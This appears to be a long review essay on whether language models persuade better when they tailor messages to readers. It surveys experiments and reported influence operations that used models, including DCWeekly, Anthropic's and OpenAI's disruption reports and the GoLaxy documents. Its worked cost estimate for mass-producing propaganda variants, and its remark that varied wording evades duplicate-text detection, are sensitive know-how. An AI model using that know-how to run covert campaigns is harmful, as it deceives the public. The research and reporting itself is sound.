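A sponsor who knows that one reader is a retired officer and another a young nurse could send them different arguments for the same carbon tax. Several teams have tested whether language models persuade people better this way. Some report that tailoring makes a model's messages more persuasive, and others that it adds nothing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams compared the tailored messages with.

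### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

In the earlier example of an audience split equally between liberals and conservatives, the household cost message could move everybody by 8 points.

| Message | Liberals | Conservatives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| National strength | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Household cost | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A sponsor who tailors sends the fairness message to liberals and the national strength message to conservatives, and moves the average reader by 8 points. A researcher with these numbers could report a large effect of tailoring, a medium one or none:

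| Tailored message compared with | Calculation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 8 − 0 | 8 |
| A mismatched message | 8 − 4 | 4 |
| The best generic message | 8 − 8 | 0 |

All three figures are correct, but only the comparison with the best generic message measures what a propagandist gains by tailoring. The 8-point figure shows that the tailored texts persuade, which any competent text might do. The 4-point figure shows that it matters who gets which text, but no sponsor would deliberately send liberals the argument meant for conservatives. A sponsor who didn't tailor would send everyone the household cost message, which works just as well.

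How much tailoring adds also depends on how good the generic message is. Without the household cost message, tailoring would add 2 points, as in the earlier example. A researcher who picks a weak generic message will therefore overestimate the value of tailoring.

### Experiments that favour tailoring

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. In one, 192 people read five speeches for climate action that ChatGPT had written, each to appeal to one of the five moral foundations. Readers divided 100 points among the speeches by how persuasive they found them, then answered a questionnaire about their own moral values.

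People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the speech built on that value, but the link was modest. For example, someone one standard deviation higher on loyalty gave the loyalty speech about 0.17 standard deviations more points. There was no reliable link for care or purity. Political ideology predicted the points about as well as the questionnaire did, with more liberal readers giving more points to the care and fairness speeches combined.

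Dividing points measures which speech people prefer, not whether any speech changed their minds, because even someone who rejects climate action altogether has 100 points to divide. The method also compares matched speeches with mismatched ones. A later experiment removed the side-by-side comparison by giving each of 320 people either the fairness speech or the loyalty speech. Readers again rated a speech as more effective when it suited their ideology, but the match did not reliably change how much they said they would donate to the politician.

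Matz and colleagues compared tailored texts with generic ones only in their last experiment, which used advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers. They already knew the personalities of 297 people from earlier studies, and ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement to suit their most distinctive trait. People rated the tailored Rome advertisement 0.43 higher on a seven-point scale than the generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the trainers, neither difference was reliable.

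This is real evidence on the comparison that matters, but it is hard to extend to propaganda. The generic advertisement was one of five that ChatGPT wrote from a single plain sentence, and nobody had chosen it as the best available. Participants also never read an advertisement tailored to someone else. Asking the model to write for a curious or disorganised traveller gives it something specific to write about, which might have made the advertisement livelier for any reader, including readers it wasn't tailored to.

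Matz and colleagues tested 33 effects across their seven experiments, and 20 were statistically significant. Nearly all of the 33 concern matched and mismatched texts, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much matching helps and how much mismatching hurts.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied real political advertisements from Facebook in Britain. They looked at one personality trait, openness to experience, roughly a liking for the new over the familiar. In two experiments, people rated ten original advertisements. In two more, people rated versions that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people high or low in openness.

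Readers found an advertisement less persuasive the worse it fitted their personality. For ChatGPT's versions, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is less than 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was more than twice as large for the original advertisements, and for GPT-3's versions it could have been due to chance.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up. They calculate that if 100,000 people saw advertisements that fitted them perfectly, instead of advertisements with a typical degree of mismatch, another 2,490 would be persuaded. But they count people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the middle of the scale. An increase in that count can look large even when the average rating has barely moved, as can an increase in the share of readers who agree with a thesis. The calculation also compares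 well-fitted advertisements with ill-fitting ones, so it does not show how many more people a campaign would persuade than with its best generic advertisement.

Both teams relied mostly on people's own ratings of how persuasive a text was. Simchon and colleagues defend this with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, though that leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats rated persuasiveness and changes in attitude as separate outcomes, citing experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality altered trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

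### Tests against a generic message

Few experiments have compared messages tailored to the reader with untailored ones. Only one of the studies in Hölbling and colleagues' 2025 review of research on AI persuasion explicitly used personalisation.

The clearest test comes from Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, because it contains all three comparisons. The 8,587 participants gave details such as their age, gender, education, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words on the spot. Some people read a message tailored to their own details, some read one tailored to incorrect details, and some read a generic message that GPT-4 had written without any information about the reader. A control group read no message. The table shows the persuasive effects in points:

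| Issue | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All four issues | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Correct tailoring seems to work well compared with no message, with an effect of 4.8 points. Its advantage over wrong tailoring is only 1.7 points, which could be chance. It did 1.4 points worse than the generic message, which could also be chance. The reported p-value for this last difference implies a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the result is compatible with tailoring adding up to about 1 point over the generic message, but not with a large gain.

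The NATO messages show that comparing tailored messages only with mismatched ones can be misleading. Correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 4.7 points, a highly significant difference that could have been taken as strong evidence for microtargeting. But the generic message beat the correctly tailored ones by 2.8 points. A sponsor who collected personal details to tailor messages on this issue would have been less persuasive than one who sent everyone the generic message.

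Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best case for a policy may appeal to nearly everyone, which would make tailoring it to personal details unnecessary. GPT-4's picture of what different groups believe may have been inaccurate. Or it may have been accurate about a group's average opinion, but the messages were written to a stereotype, which puts off the many members who don't fit it. Readers barely noticed the tailoring, which makes a failure by the model plausible. Compared with readers of the generic message, those who got a correctly tailored one were only about 4 percentage points more likely to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves.

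Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, based on two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion, unless the person was neutral. For the tailored messages, it also received the person's age, gender, race, religion, income, occupation, home town, party and other details, and was told not to mention them openly. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

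Tailored and generic messages had about the same effect. Across all the kinds of persuasion tested, including conversations, people's views generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably have detected a difference of more than about 1.5 points between two kinds of message. They also found no significant advantage for tailoring among people who started with liberal, conservative or neutral views on the issue.

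One of their checks limits what we can conclude about framing from the result. They had GPT-4o summarize each text's main argument in one sentence, then mapped how similar the summaries were. The full texts of tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, but their summaries overlapped heavily. This overlap helps a psychologist who wants to separate the effect of tailoring from the quality of the arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 mostly reworded the same reasons for different people, whereas an emphasis frame gives them different reasons. A sponsor who sent liberals the fairness message and conservatives the national strength message would be tailoring more deeply than GPT-4 seems to have done here.

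### Arguing in a partisan's voice

Differences should be larger when a model writes as a member of the reader's own party. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, with 4,955 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats. GPT-4 wrote messages for and against the claims that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. It wrote as a partisan Democrat, as a partisan Republican or without a persona. For the partisan personas, the researchers told it to use the party's language and beliefs without revealing the party.

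In the table below, a positive number means that a persona from the reader's own party was more persuasive.

| Messages | Own party compared with other party | Own party compared with no persona |
|---|---|---|
| All messages for a claim | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| All messages against a claim | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| "Elections are rigged" | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Against vaccine mandates | 3.7 | −0.3 |

Averaged across issues, matching the persona to the reader had no reliable effect. Matching personas beat mismatched ones by 1.71 points when arguing for a claim, but that difference could be due to chance. A matching persona did clearly better in two cases, by 4.26 points when arguing that elections are rigged and by 3.69 points when arguing against vaccine mandates.

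Compared with the message that had no persona, the matched persona has no advantage on vaccine mandates, so the mismatched persona must have done worse than plain GPT-4. On rigged elections, an advantage of 2.55 points remains, but it is no longer significant once Hackenburg and colleagues correct for the number of tests. A partisan voice may still help with this kind of claim. People cannot easily check for themselves whether an election was rigged, so they may rely more on whether the writer seems to share their outlook. The experiment did not test that explanation.

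Readers identified the persona's party correctly only 46% of the time, and those who don't recognise a persona's party are unlikely to be swayed by loyalty to it. An actual influence operation could state the party of its fake accounts openly. Earlier research has found such party cues persuasive, so the experiment may understate how persuasive an openly partisan account could be. That added persuasion would come from who seems to be speaking rather than from how the argument is framed.

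The experiment also included messages by eight professional political consultants, all Democrats. GPT-4 writing in the voice of the reader's party beat the consultants by about 5 to 7 points on the three right-leaning positions, but not reliably on the left-leaning ones. The consultants may have been worse at arguing against their own beliefs. GPT-4 without a persona also beat them on the right-leaning positions, by 3 to 6 points, so a sponsor who wants to reach people on the other side may benefit from using a model even if tailoring adds nothing.

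### Personalised conversations

The most precise estimate of the gain comes from the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested three ways of giving a model information about the person it was talking to. The simplest was to add the person's initial rating of the issue, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second was to train models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, explanations and nine demographic and political details. The third was to give the same information to the separate model that picked the most persuasive reply.

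Overall, personalisation made the models 0.43 points more persuasive, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64. The persuasive effect without it was 8.5 points, so personalisation added about 5%. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation did, and it requires no information about the reader.

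This result shows that the gain is not exactly zero, at least in conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even small effects can matter at scale. But their baseline was not a generic message, because over seven exchanges a model without advance information still learns what the person thinks and can respond to it. The 0.43 points are therefore the gain from knowing these things beforehand. A static message gives the model no chance to learn, so advance information could in principle add more there, though neither Argyle's experiments nor Hackenburg and Margetts found such a gain.

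*Sensed but Not Told* notes another often-cited result, that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. This compares a model that tailors its arguments with a person, so the difference combines the effect of tailoring with any other advantage the model has over human debaters.

### Matching moral values

Moral reframing calls for a measurement of the reader's moral values, which none of these tests gave the model. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) provided one in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, an experiment on support for transgender rights. They assigned 2,877 Americans to either a conversation with GPT-4o or no conversation. Everyone first answered a questionnaire on the five moral foundations, and GPT-4o used the answers to argue from each person's strongest values. Someone who valued loyalty might hear about families who stood by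 a transgender child, and someone who valued authority might hear about the position of medical associations.

People who had a conversation of about six exchanges felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had none. A week later, the difference was smaller and no longer reliable. In the conversation group, 12.2% of people dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways and still found an immediate effect, though under the most pessimistic assumptions the change in warmth could have been zero.

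Crabtree and colleagues compared matched conversations only with no conversation, and they acknowledge that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of matching. They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the transcripts for how much GPT-4o had relied on each foundation. By its scores, GPT-4o relied most on fairness in roughly nine in ten conversations, whatever the person's priorities. It adjusted a little, for example by giving loyalty slightly more weight with people who valued it. But only 36% of conversations drew mainly on the person's two strongest foundations, while 48% drew on one of them and 16% on neither.

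People changed more when the match was better. A complete match on the top two foundations was associated with about 4.8 points more warmth than no match, but again the link had disappeared a week later. Nobody randomly assigned the quality of the match, so this is a correlation. When a chatbot nearly always argues from fairness, the well-matched people are mostly those who already care about fairness, and they may be easier to persuade on this subject. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for people's scores on fairness and care, their ideology and their initial warmth, which weakens that explanation but does not rule it out. It is also possible that good matching works but GPT-4o rarely achieved it.

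### The cost of a wrong guess

A tailored message can also be worse than a generic one if the sponsor misjudges the reader. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested this in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* with short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote posts for 24 profiles that combined age, gender, political leaning and religiosity, such as an older, right-leaning, religious man. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, each person saw six posts and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Two posts fitted the participant's profile, two were generic, and two fitted someone as different as possible.

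In both experiments, people rated GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. In the second, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.55 for wrong tailoring, 4.94 for generic posts and 4.93 for correct tailoring. Correct tailoring thus didn't improve on generic posts, and wrong tailoring lowered ratings by about 0.4 points. Wrong tailoring did not lower ratings for posts by human writers. Perhaps the model relied more on the description of the audience than human writers did, so its post for a devout grandfather was more jarring to a young atheist.

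The donations gave tailoring somewhat more support. In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised more than wrongly tailored ones but no more than generic ones. In the second, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and wrongly tailored ones 11.0%. This is a real advantage over generic posts in behaviour, but it amounts to about a quarter of a cent per post. People also saw all six appeals on one page and divided a fixed sum among them, so the result is better evidence of which charities they favoured than of whether tailoring makes people more generous.

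Whether tailoring pays depends on how often the sponsor guesses right. Suppose that a correct match gains *g* points over the generic message, a wrong match loses *c* points, and the sponsor describes a share *p* of readers correctly. The average gain is:

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Tailoring does better than sending everyone the same message only if *p*, the share of readers the sponsor matches correctly, is greater than *c* ÷ (*g* + *c*), where *g* is the gain from a correct match and *c* is the loss from a wrong one. With a gain of 1 point and a loss of 3, the sponsor has to be right about more than 75% of readers. A sponsor that relies on the model's assumptions about an unfamiliar country may fall short, because those assumptions can be badly wrong.

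*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) found a similar penalty for mismatched moral frames. In three experiments with 3,455 people, climate messages built on a person's actual top moral value modestly increased outcomes such as concern and support for climate policies. Messages built on a wrong assumption about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. Campaigners would most often use moral reframing on these readers, and a campaign that knows only their party has to guess their values.

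### Do readers differ enough?

For tailoring to help, the message that works best for one group has to work less well than some other message for another group. It is not enough for one group to be easier to persuade. If the household cost message moves liberals by 10 points and conservatives by 2, but every other message moves conservatives by less than 2, the sponsor should still send it to everyone. More formally:

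gain from tailoring = average effect when each group gets its own best message − average effect of the best single message

When the same message comes first in every group, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero, however skilful the writer.

The climate megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues suggests that the gain from matching a frame to the reader is often small. The successful messages moved attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and their persuasiveness varied little between parties. Voelkel and colleagues regard this as inconsistent with theories that predict different effects for targeted messages. Party is only one way to divide an audience, and dividing it by age, personality or a combination of traits might reveal larger differences. But climate change is among the most partisan issues in American politics, and it is where moral reframing became famous. If party makes little difference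 to which messages work there, it probably would not matter much more on less partisan issues.

Reinero and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their experiments, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. This is consistent with the surveys that find moral differences between the two groups. Suppose liberals rate care at 4.8 out of 5 and purity at 2.5, while conservatives rate care at 4.5 and purity at 4.0. The groups differ greatly on purity, but both put care first. A campaigner who hears that conservatives value purity more than liberals do may conclude that a purity message suits conservatives best, when an appeal to care would suit most of them better. That appeal would also suit most liberals, which makes it a strong generic message.

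Personality research has found something similar. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026), GPT-4 wrote messages for people high or low in certain traits, and Chinese participants read them. In the first experiment, participants strongly preferred the flu vaccination message meant for people low in openness, who tend to like the practical and familiar, regardless of their own personality. Practical messages about a smartwatch also did better overall, probably because the alternative praised the watch as an expression of individuality and gave little information about what it does. A sponsor would have gained more by sending everyone the practical version than by matching the message to each reader's openness.

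### Would richer data or better models help?

The best objection to these findings is that the experiments tested crude tailoring by now-outdated models. In a published letter, Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no benefit from tailoring, because they gave GPT-4 simple demographic details instead of rich psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that party, race, age and gender have long been known to shape political attitudes and are the details campaigns actually have. But they agree that tailoring might help with better models or other methods, and they had already described their result as a possible lower bound.

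So far, there is at best modest evidence that knowing more about readers makes messages more persuasive. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, each additional detail about the reader was associated with 0.13 points more persuasion. At that rate, going from one detail to nine would add about 1 point, and the true figure could be zero. The *Science* study went beyond demographics and gave models each person's own explanation of their opinion, which is probably more useful for persuading them than a personality score. The gain was still under a point. Reinero and colleagues used people's actual top moral value and found a modest benefit.

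Better instructions may matter more than extra data. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to mention the same main features in every version and vary only the style, matching messages to personality worked more reliably. Without that instruction, the model had sometimes dropped the best arguments to suit a trait. This supports the idea that earlier tests underestimated the effect of tailoring. But Xu and colleagues compared messages written for opposite personalities with each other, so their experiments do not show that the improved versions would work better than a good generic message.

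A sponsor can also test messages instead of guessing which will work. Argyle and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Tappin and colleagues tested messages on people, then used machine learning to choose a message for each kind of person. Hackenburg and Margetts call it the most extensive evaluation of microtargeting until then, and report that microtargeting had a significant advantage over other strategies, but only on some issues. This method doesn't require a model to understand conservatives or Moroccans, because the test results show what works. But it requires a large sample of the target population, which may be hard for a foreign influence operation to get. The same test would also reveal the best generic message.

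The newest models in the personalisation experiments date from early 2025, and today's are far more capable. They may describe readers more accurately and build a different argument for each, whereas GPT-4 mostly changed the wording. But a more capable model also writes better generic messages, so greater ability does not by itself widen the gap between tailored and generic messages. Even with perfect information about every reader, the gain from tailoring is limited by how differently readers respond to messages, and the megastudy suggests that those differences are small, at least between parties.

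## How propagandists have used language models

Tailoring adds little to a message's effect in most experiments, but propagandists have other reasons to use a language model. A model can write about current news in many languages, and each new version of a text costs about a cent. It also words each version differently, so investigators can't find a campaign just by searching for repeated text.

Researchers and AI companies have documented many influence operations (coordinated campaigns, usually with a hidden sponsor) that used language models. They have plenty of evidence of what these operations produced, much less evidence that sponsors framed messages differently for different groups, and hardly any on whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

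### What 100,000 versions cost

Companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The customer's instructions count as input and the model's text as output:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

In late 2024, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o. Newer models have different prices, but this example uses GPT-4o because it wrote some of the 200-word messages tested on British readers. Suppose a sponsor wants 100,000 versions of a 200-word argument for a carbon tax. For each version, the model reads about 400 tokens of instructions and writes about 270 tokens of text. It then checks that the draft has the right frame and position, reading about 500 tokens and writing 10.

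| Step | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 40 million tokens, $100 | 27 million tokens, $270 | $370 |
| Checking | 50 million tokens, $125 | 1 million tokens, $10 | $135 |
| Total | $225 | $280 | $505 |

If half the drafts fail the check, the sponsor needs twice as many, and the total is $1,010, or about one cent per usable message. Many newer models generate long reasoning text before they answer, and customers pay for that text too. Even if this made the job ten times as expensive, it would cost about $10,000. A sponsor that runs a small model on its own computer pays only for hardware and electricity.

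A person who spent 20 minutes on each message would need about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. But writing is only part of a campaign's work. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the agency's campaign around the 2016 US election. That is 2.5 items per person per week, far fewer than one person could write in that time. Either the count leaves out much of what the agency published, or the staff spent most of their time on other work, such as running fake accounts.

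OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user drafted plans for covert campaigns in Africa, including a network of local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The text for such a campaign might now cost $1,000, but the agents and events would cost as much as before.

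Few issues have more than a dozen or so distinct frames, so most of the 100,000 carbon tax messages would give the same reasons in new words. The rewording is still useful to propagandists. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, which repeatedly post one message written by a person. Propagandists repeat claims because people tend to believe a claim more when they have met it before, but identical wording makes a campaign easy to recognise. A language model lets them reword the claim each time they post it.

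### DCWeekly before and after September 2023

DCWeekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet, with journalists who did not exist. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. It had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles were probably there to make it look genuine.

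Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed an almost complete record of the site before its exposure, comprising 22,889 articles published from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles nearly word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. From that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched an article that another site had published the same day. One of the first new articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

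Other notes by the model remained in the published text and show what the operators had asked for. In one, the model described the tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine". In another, it wrote that the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". The model also scored possible source articles for importance, which presumably helped the operators choose between them.

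Before the switch, the operators depended on articles that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards they drew mainly on Fox News and Russian state media, and could use the model to translate a report or add that slant. They used the same technique as rewriting a headline for conservatives, but for a whole news site.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues excluded the two months before the switch from the baseline because the site had published much less then, which would have made the increase look larger. They used the busier period before those months instead.

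They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. One of their measures does not quite show this, because it scores the mix of topics within each article, and the wider choice of sources is better evidence. A program sorted the vocabulary into 28 topics and calculated how evenly each article was spread across them. The score, called entropy, is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero.

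A second program estimated how strongly each article matched a description, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Description | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 probably explains some of the change, but mentions of guns and crime still rose after Wack and colleagues adjusted for articles about Israel and Ukraine. The researchers can't tell whether the operators wanted more crime stories or got them as a side effect of the new sources.

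A before-and-after comparison like this one can show that output jumped at a particular date, which makes a slow trend an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate the model's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The operators might have hired people or received more money in September 2023, and the slump beforehand could mean that they were reorganising. The study also had no similar site that kept copying articles throughout to compare against. Still, the model took over the rewriting and helped with the selection, so it very likely accounts for a good part of the increase.

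To check whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, then tested them on 880 Americans. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the difference. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods. The ratings differed by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

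The survey therefore rules out a collapse in quality, and it agrees with the earlier experiments on GPT-3 propaganda. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the site, because it used only ten articles from each period, all on one subject. The operators had been copying the work of professional writers, so GPT-3 had to write well to match it.

DCWeekly is strong evidence that a model can help a real operation produce more text without making the text noticeably less persuasive. It is not a case of tailoring, because the site gave all its readers the same slant. The survey participants were paid to read the articles, and the study did not measure how the site affected the opinions of people who came across it on their own.

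### Anthropic's nine cases

AI companies can see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, because the operators type their plans and instructions into the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. Anthropic rates most of them on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means that the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean that it spread further. Even a high rating does not show that anyone believed the content.

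| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Fitting to different groups | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Same story rewritten in opposite political directions | 2 |
| Platform linked to a Turkish technology firm, aimed at Malaysia | Software for about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news | Voters profiled by constituency | 2 |
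| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Posts, impersonation of an activist, profiles of people in Iran | Posts adjusted to different audiences | 2 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Plans, manuals and posts | Content in six languages | 3 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | At least 300 invented stories and 1,500 headlines | One audience: rural supporters of one party | 3 |
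| Operator linked to UAE officials | Reports, UN testimony, files on critics | Files on individual politicians and journalists | 3 |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | None reported | 4 |
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | None reported | 1 |
| Four users supplying Russian state media | Articles and broadcast text | Separate content for different regions | Not rated |

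The French agency comes closest to the feared use of framing in mass-produced, tailored propaganda. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, mainly for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The operators took real news stories and had Claude slant them for each national audience. They sometimes slanted the same story in opposite ideological directions or added politics to a story that had none. On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.

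Anthropic believes that the agency wrote for any client who paid. A business like this may use different frames because it has different clients, while a single sponsor would use them to win different groups over to the same position. The articles look much the same either way. Most of the ones Anthropic found drew little visible engagement, and there is no sign that anyone tested whether the slanted versions worked better than a single version for all readers.

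The Malaysian platform's operators collected more data. They used census figures, election results and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty. They advertised the system as "military-grade", but Anthropic found no evidence that its content had spread to real communities, and the high viewing figures came from the operators' own software.

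The operation with the highest rating, in the Central African Republic, did not rely on tailoring. A Russian-speaking operator had Claude write stories with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, which a local radio station broadcast every day. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the president and Russia, and scored employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. The station already had an audience, which the French agency's 70 websites mostly lacked.

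Anthropic reports the most notable cases it found, not a representative sample. It often bans an operation before its audience can grow, so operations look less successful than they might have become. It also can't see anyone who uses a downloaded model. The report is good evidence of what some propagandists ask a model to do, but not of how often they do it or how well it works.

### OpenAI's cases

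OpenAI has published similar reports for longer. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That total includes scam and hacking networks as well as propaganda networks.

One of OpenAI's cases comes close to an experiment on what makes a post popular. A user linked to Rybar generated seven English posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The posts differed in wording and weren't assigned to accounts at random, but the number of followers is a much more likely explanation for the difference in views than the text.

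Chinese operators used a frame similar to the household cost message in the carbon tax example. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans from various backgrounds and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They linked to genuine news stories, so the deception was mainly about who was speaking. The operators varied the supposed speakers much more than the argument, which was always about the cost to ordinary families. A separate group of accounts, also probably run from China, criticised American tariffs. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. OpenAI is not a neutral observer here, because it depends on data centres, and accounts linked to the tariff group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

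Propagandists do not always need a model to write their main content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign built around a fake research institute with an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site. Copying still takes less work than generating, and a real academic article may look more convincing than an invented one. The campaign reached the lower end of Category Three.

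The same is true of the Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). It ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, and much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Yet this was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated as Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

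The Iranian half used the model more directly. Its operators had ChatGPT edit articles and write the emails pitching them to editors, and real news outlets published nearly 100 of the articles under the names of invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). OpenAI concluded that campaigns that placed stories in established media had reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, NPR reports. Part of the evidence for such successes comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, which they had good reason to exaggerate.

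A Chinese case shows that a large operation can still take a lot of labour. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers. The organisation employed this many people even though it had its own models, which suggests that the models had not made staff unnecessary.

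### The GoLaxy documents

The most detailed plans for tailoring propaganda to individuals come from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published an analysis of its internal documents in 2025. According to the documents, GoLaxy's system collected social media data, profiled people and generated messages suited to them, using models that included one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company had also profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans.

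Goldstein and Benson linked the system to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied doing this work, and Goldstein and Benson had no evidence that the company had used the system on the American public. A profile of a member of Congress doesn't show that the member has read a message based on it. Companies also overstate what their products can do, as the sellers of the "military-grade" Malaysian platform did.

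The documents are therefore good evidence of ambition and data collection, but they don't show how well the messages fitted their readers or whether the messages persuaded anyone. In the experiments on tailoring, personal details added little, which gives some reason to doubt that the tailoring worked.

### What people in Taiwan and India described

Developers' reports cover operators who work in secret, but many others use AI openly. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people in Taiwan around the January 2024 election and 37 in India just after its election ended that June. The Taiwanese participants were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The Indian group also included "creators", such as influencers, advertisers and political consultants.

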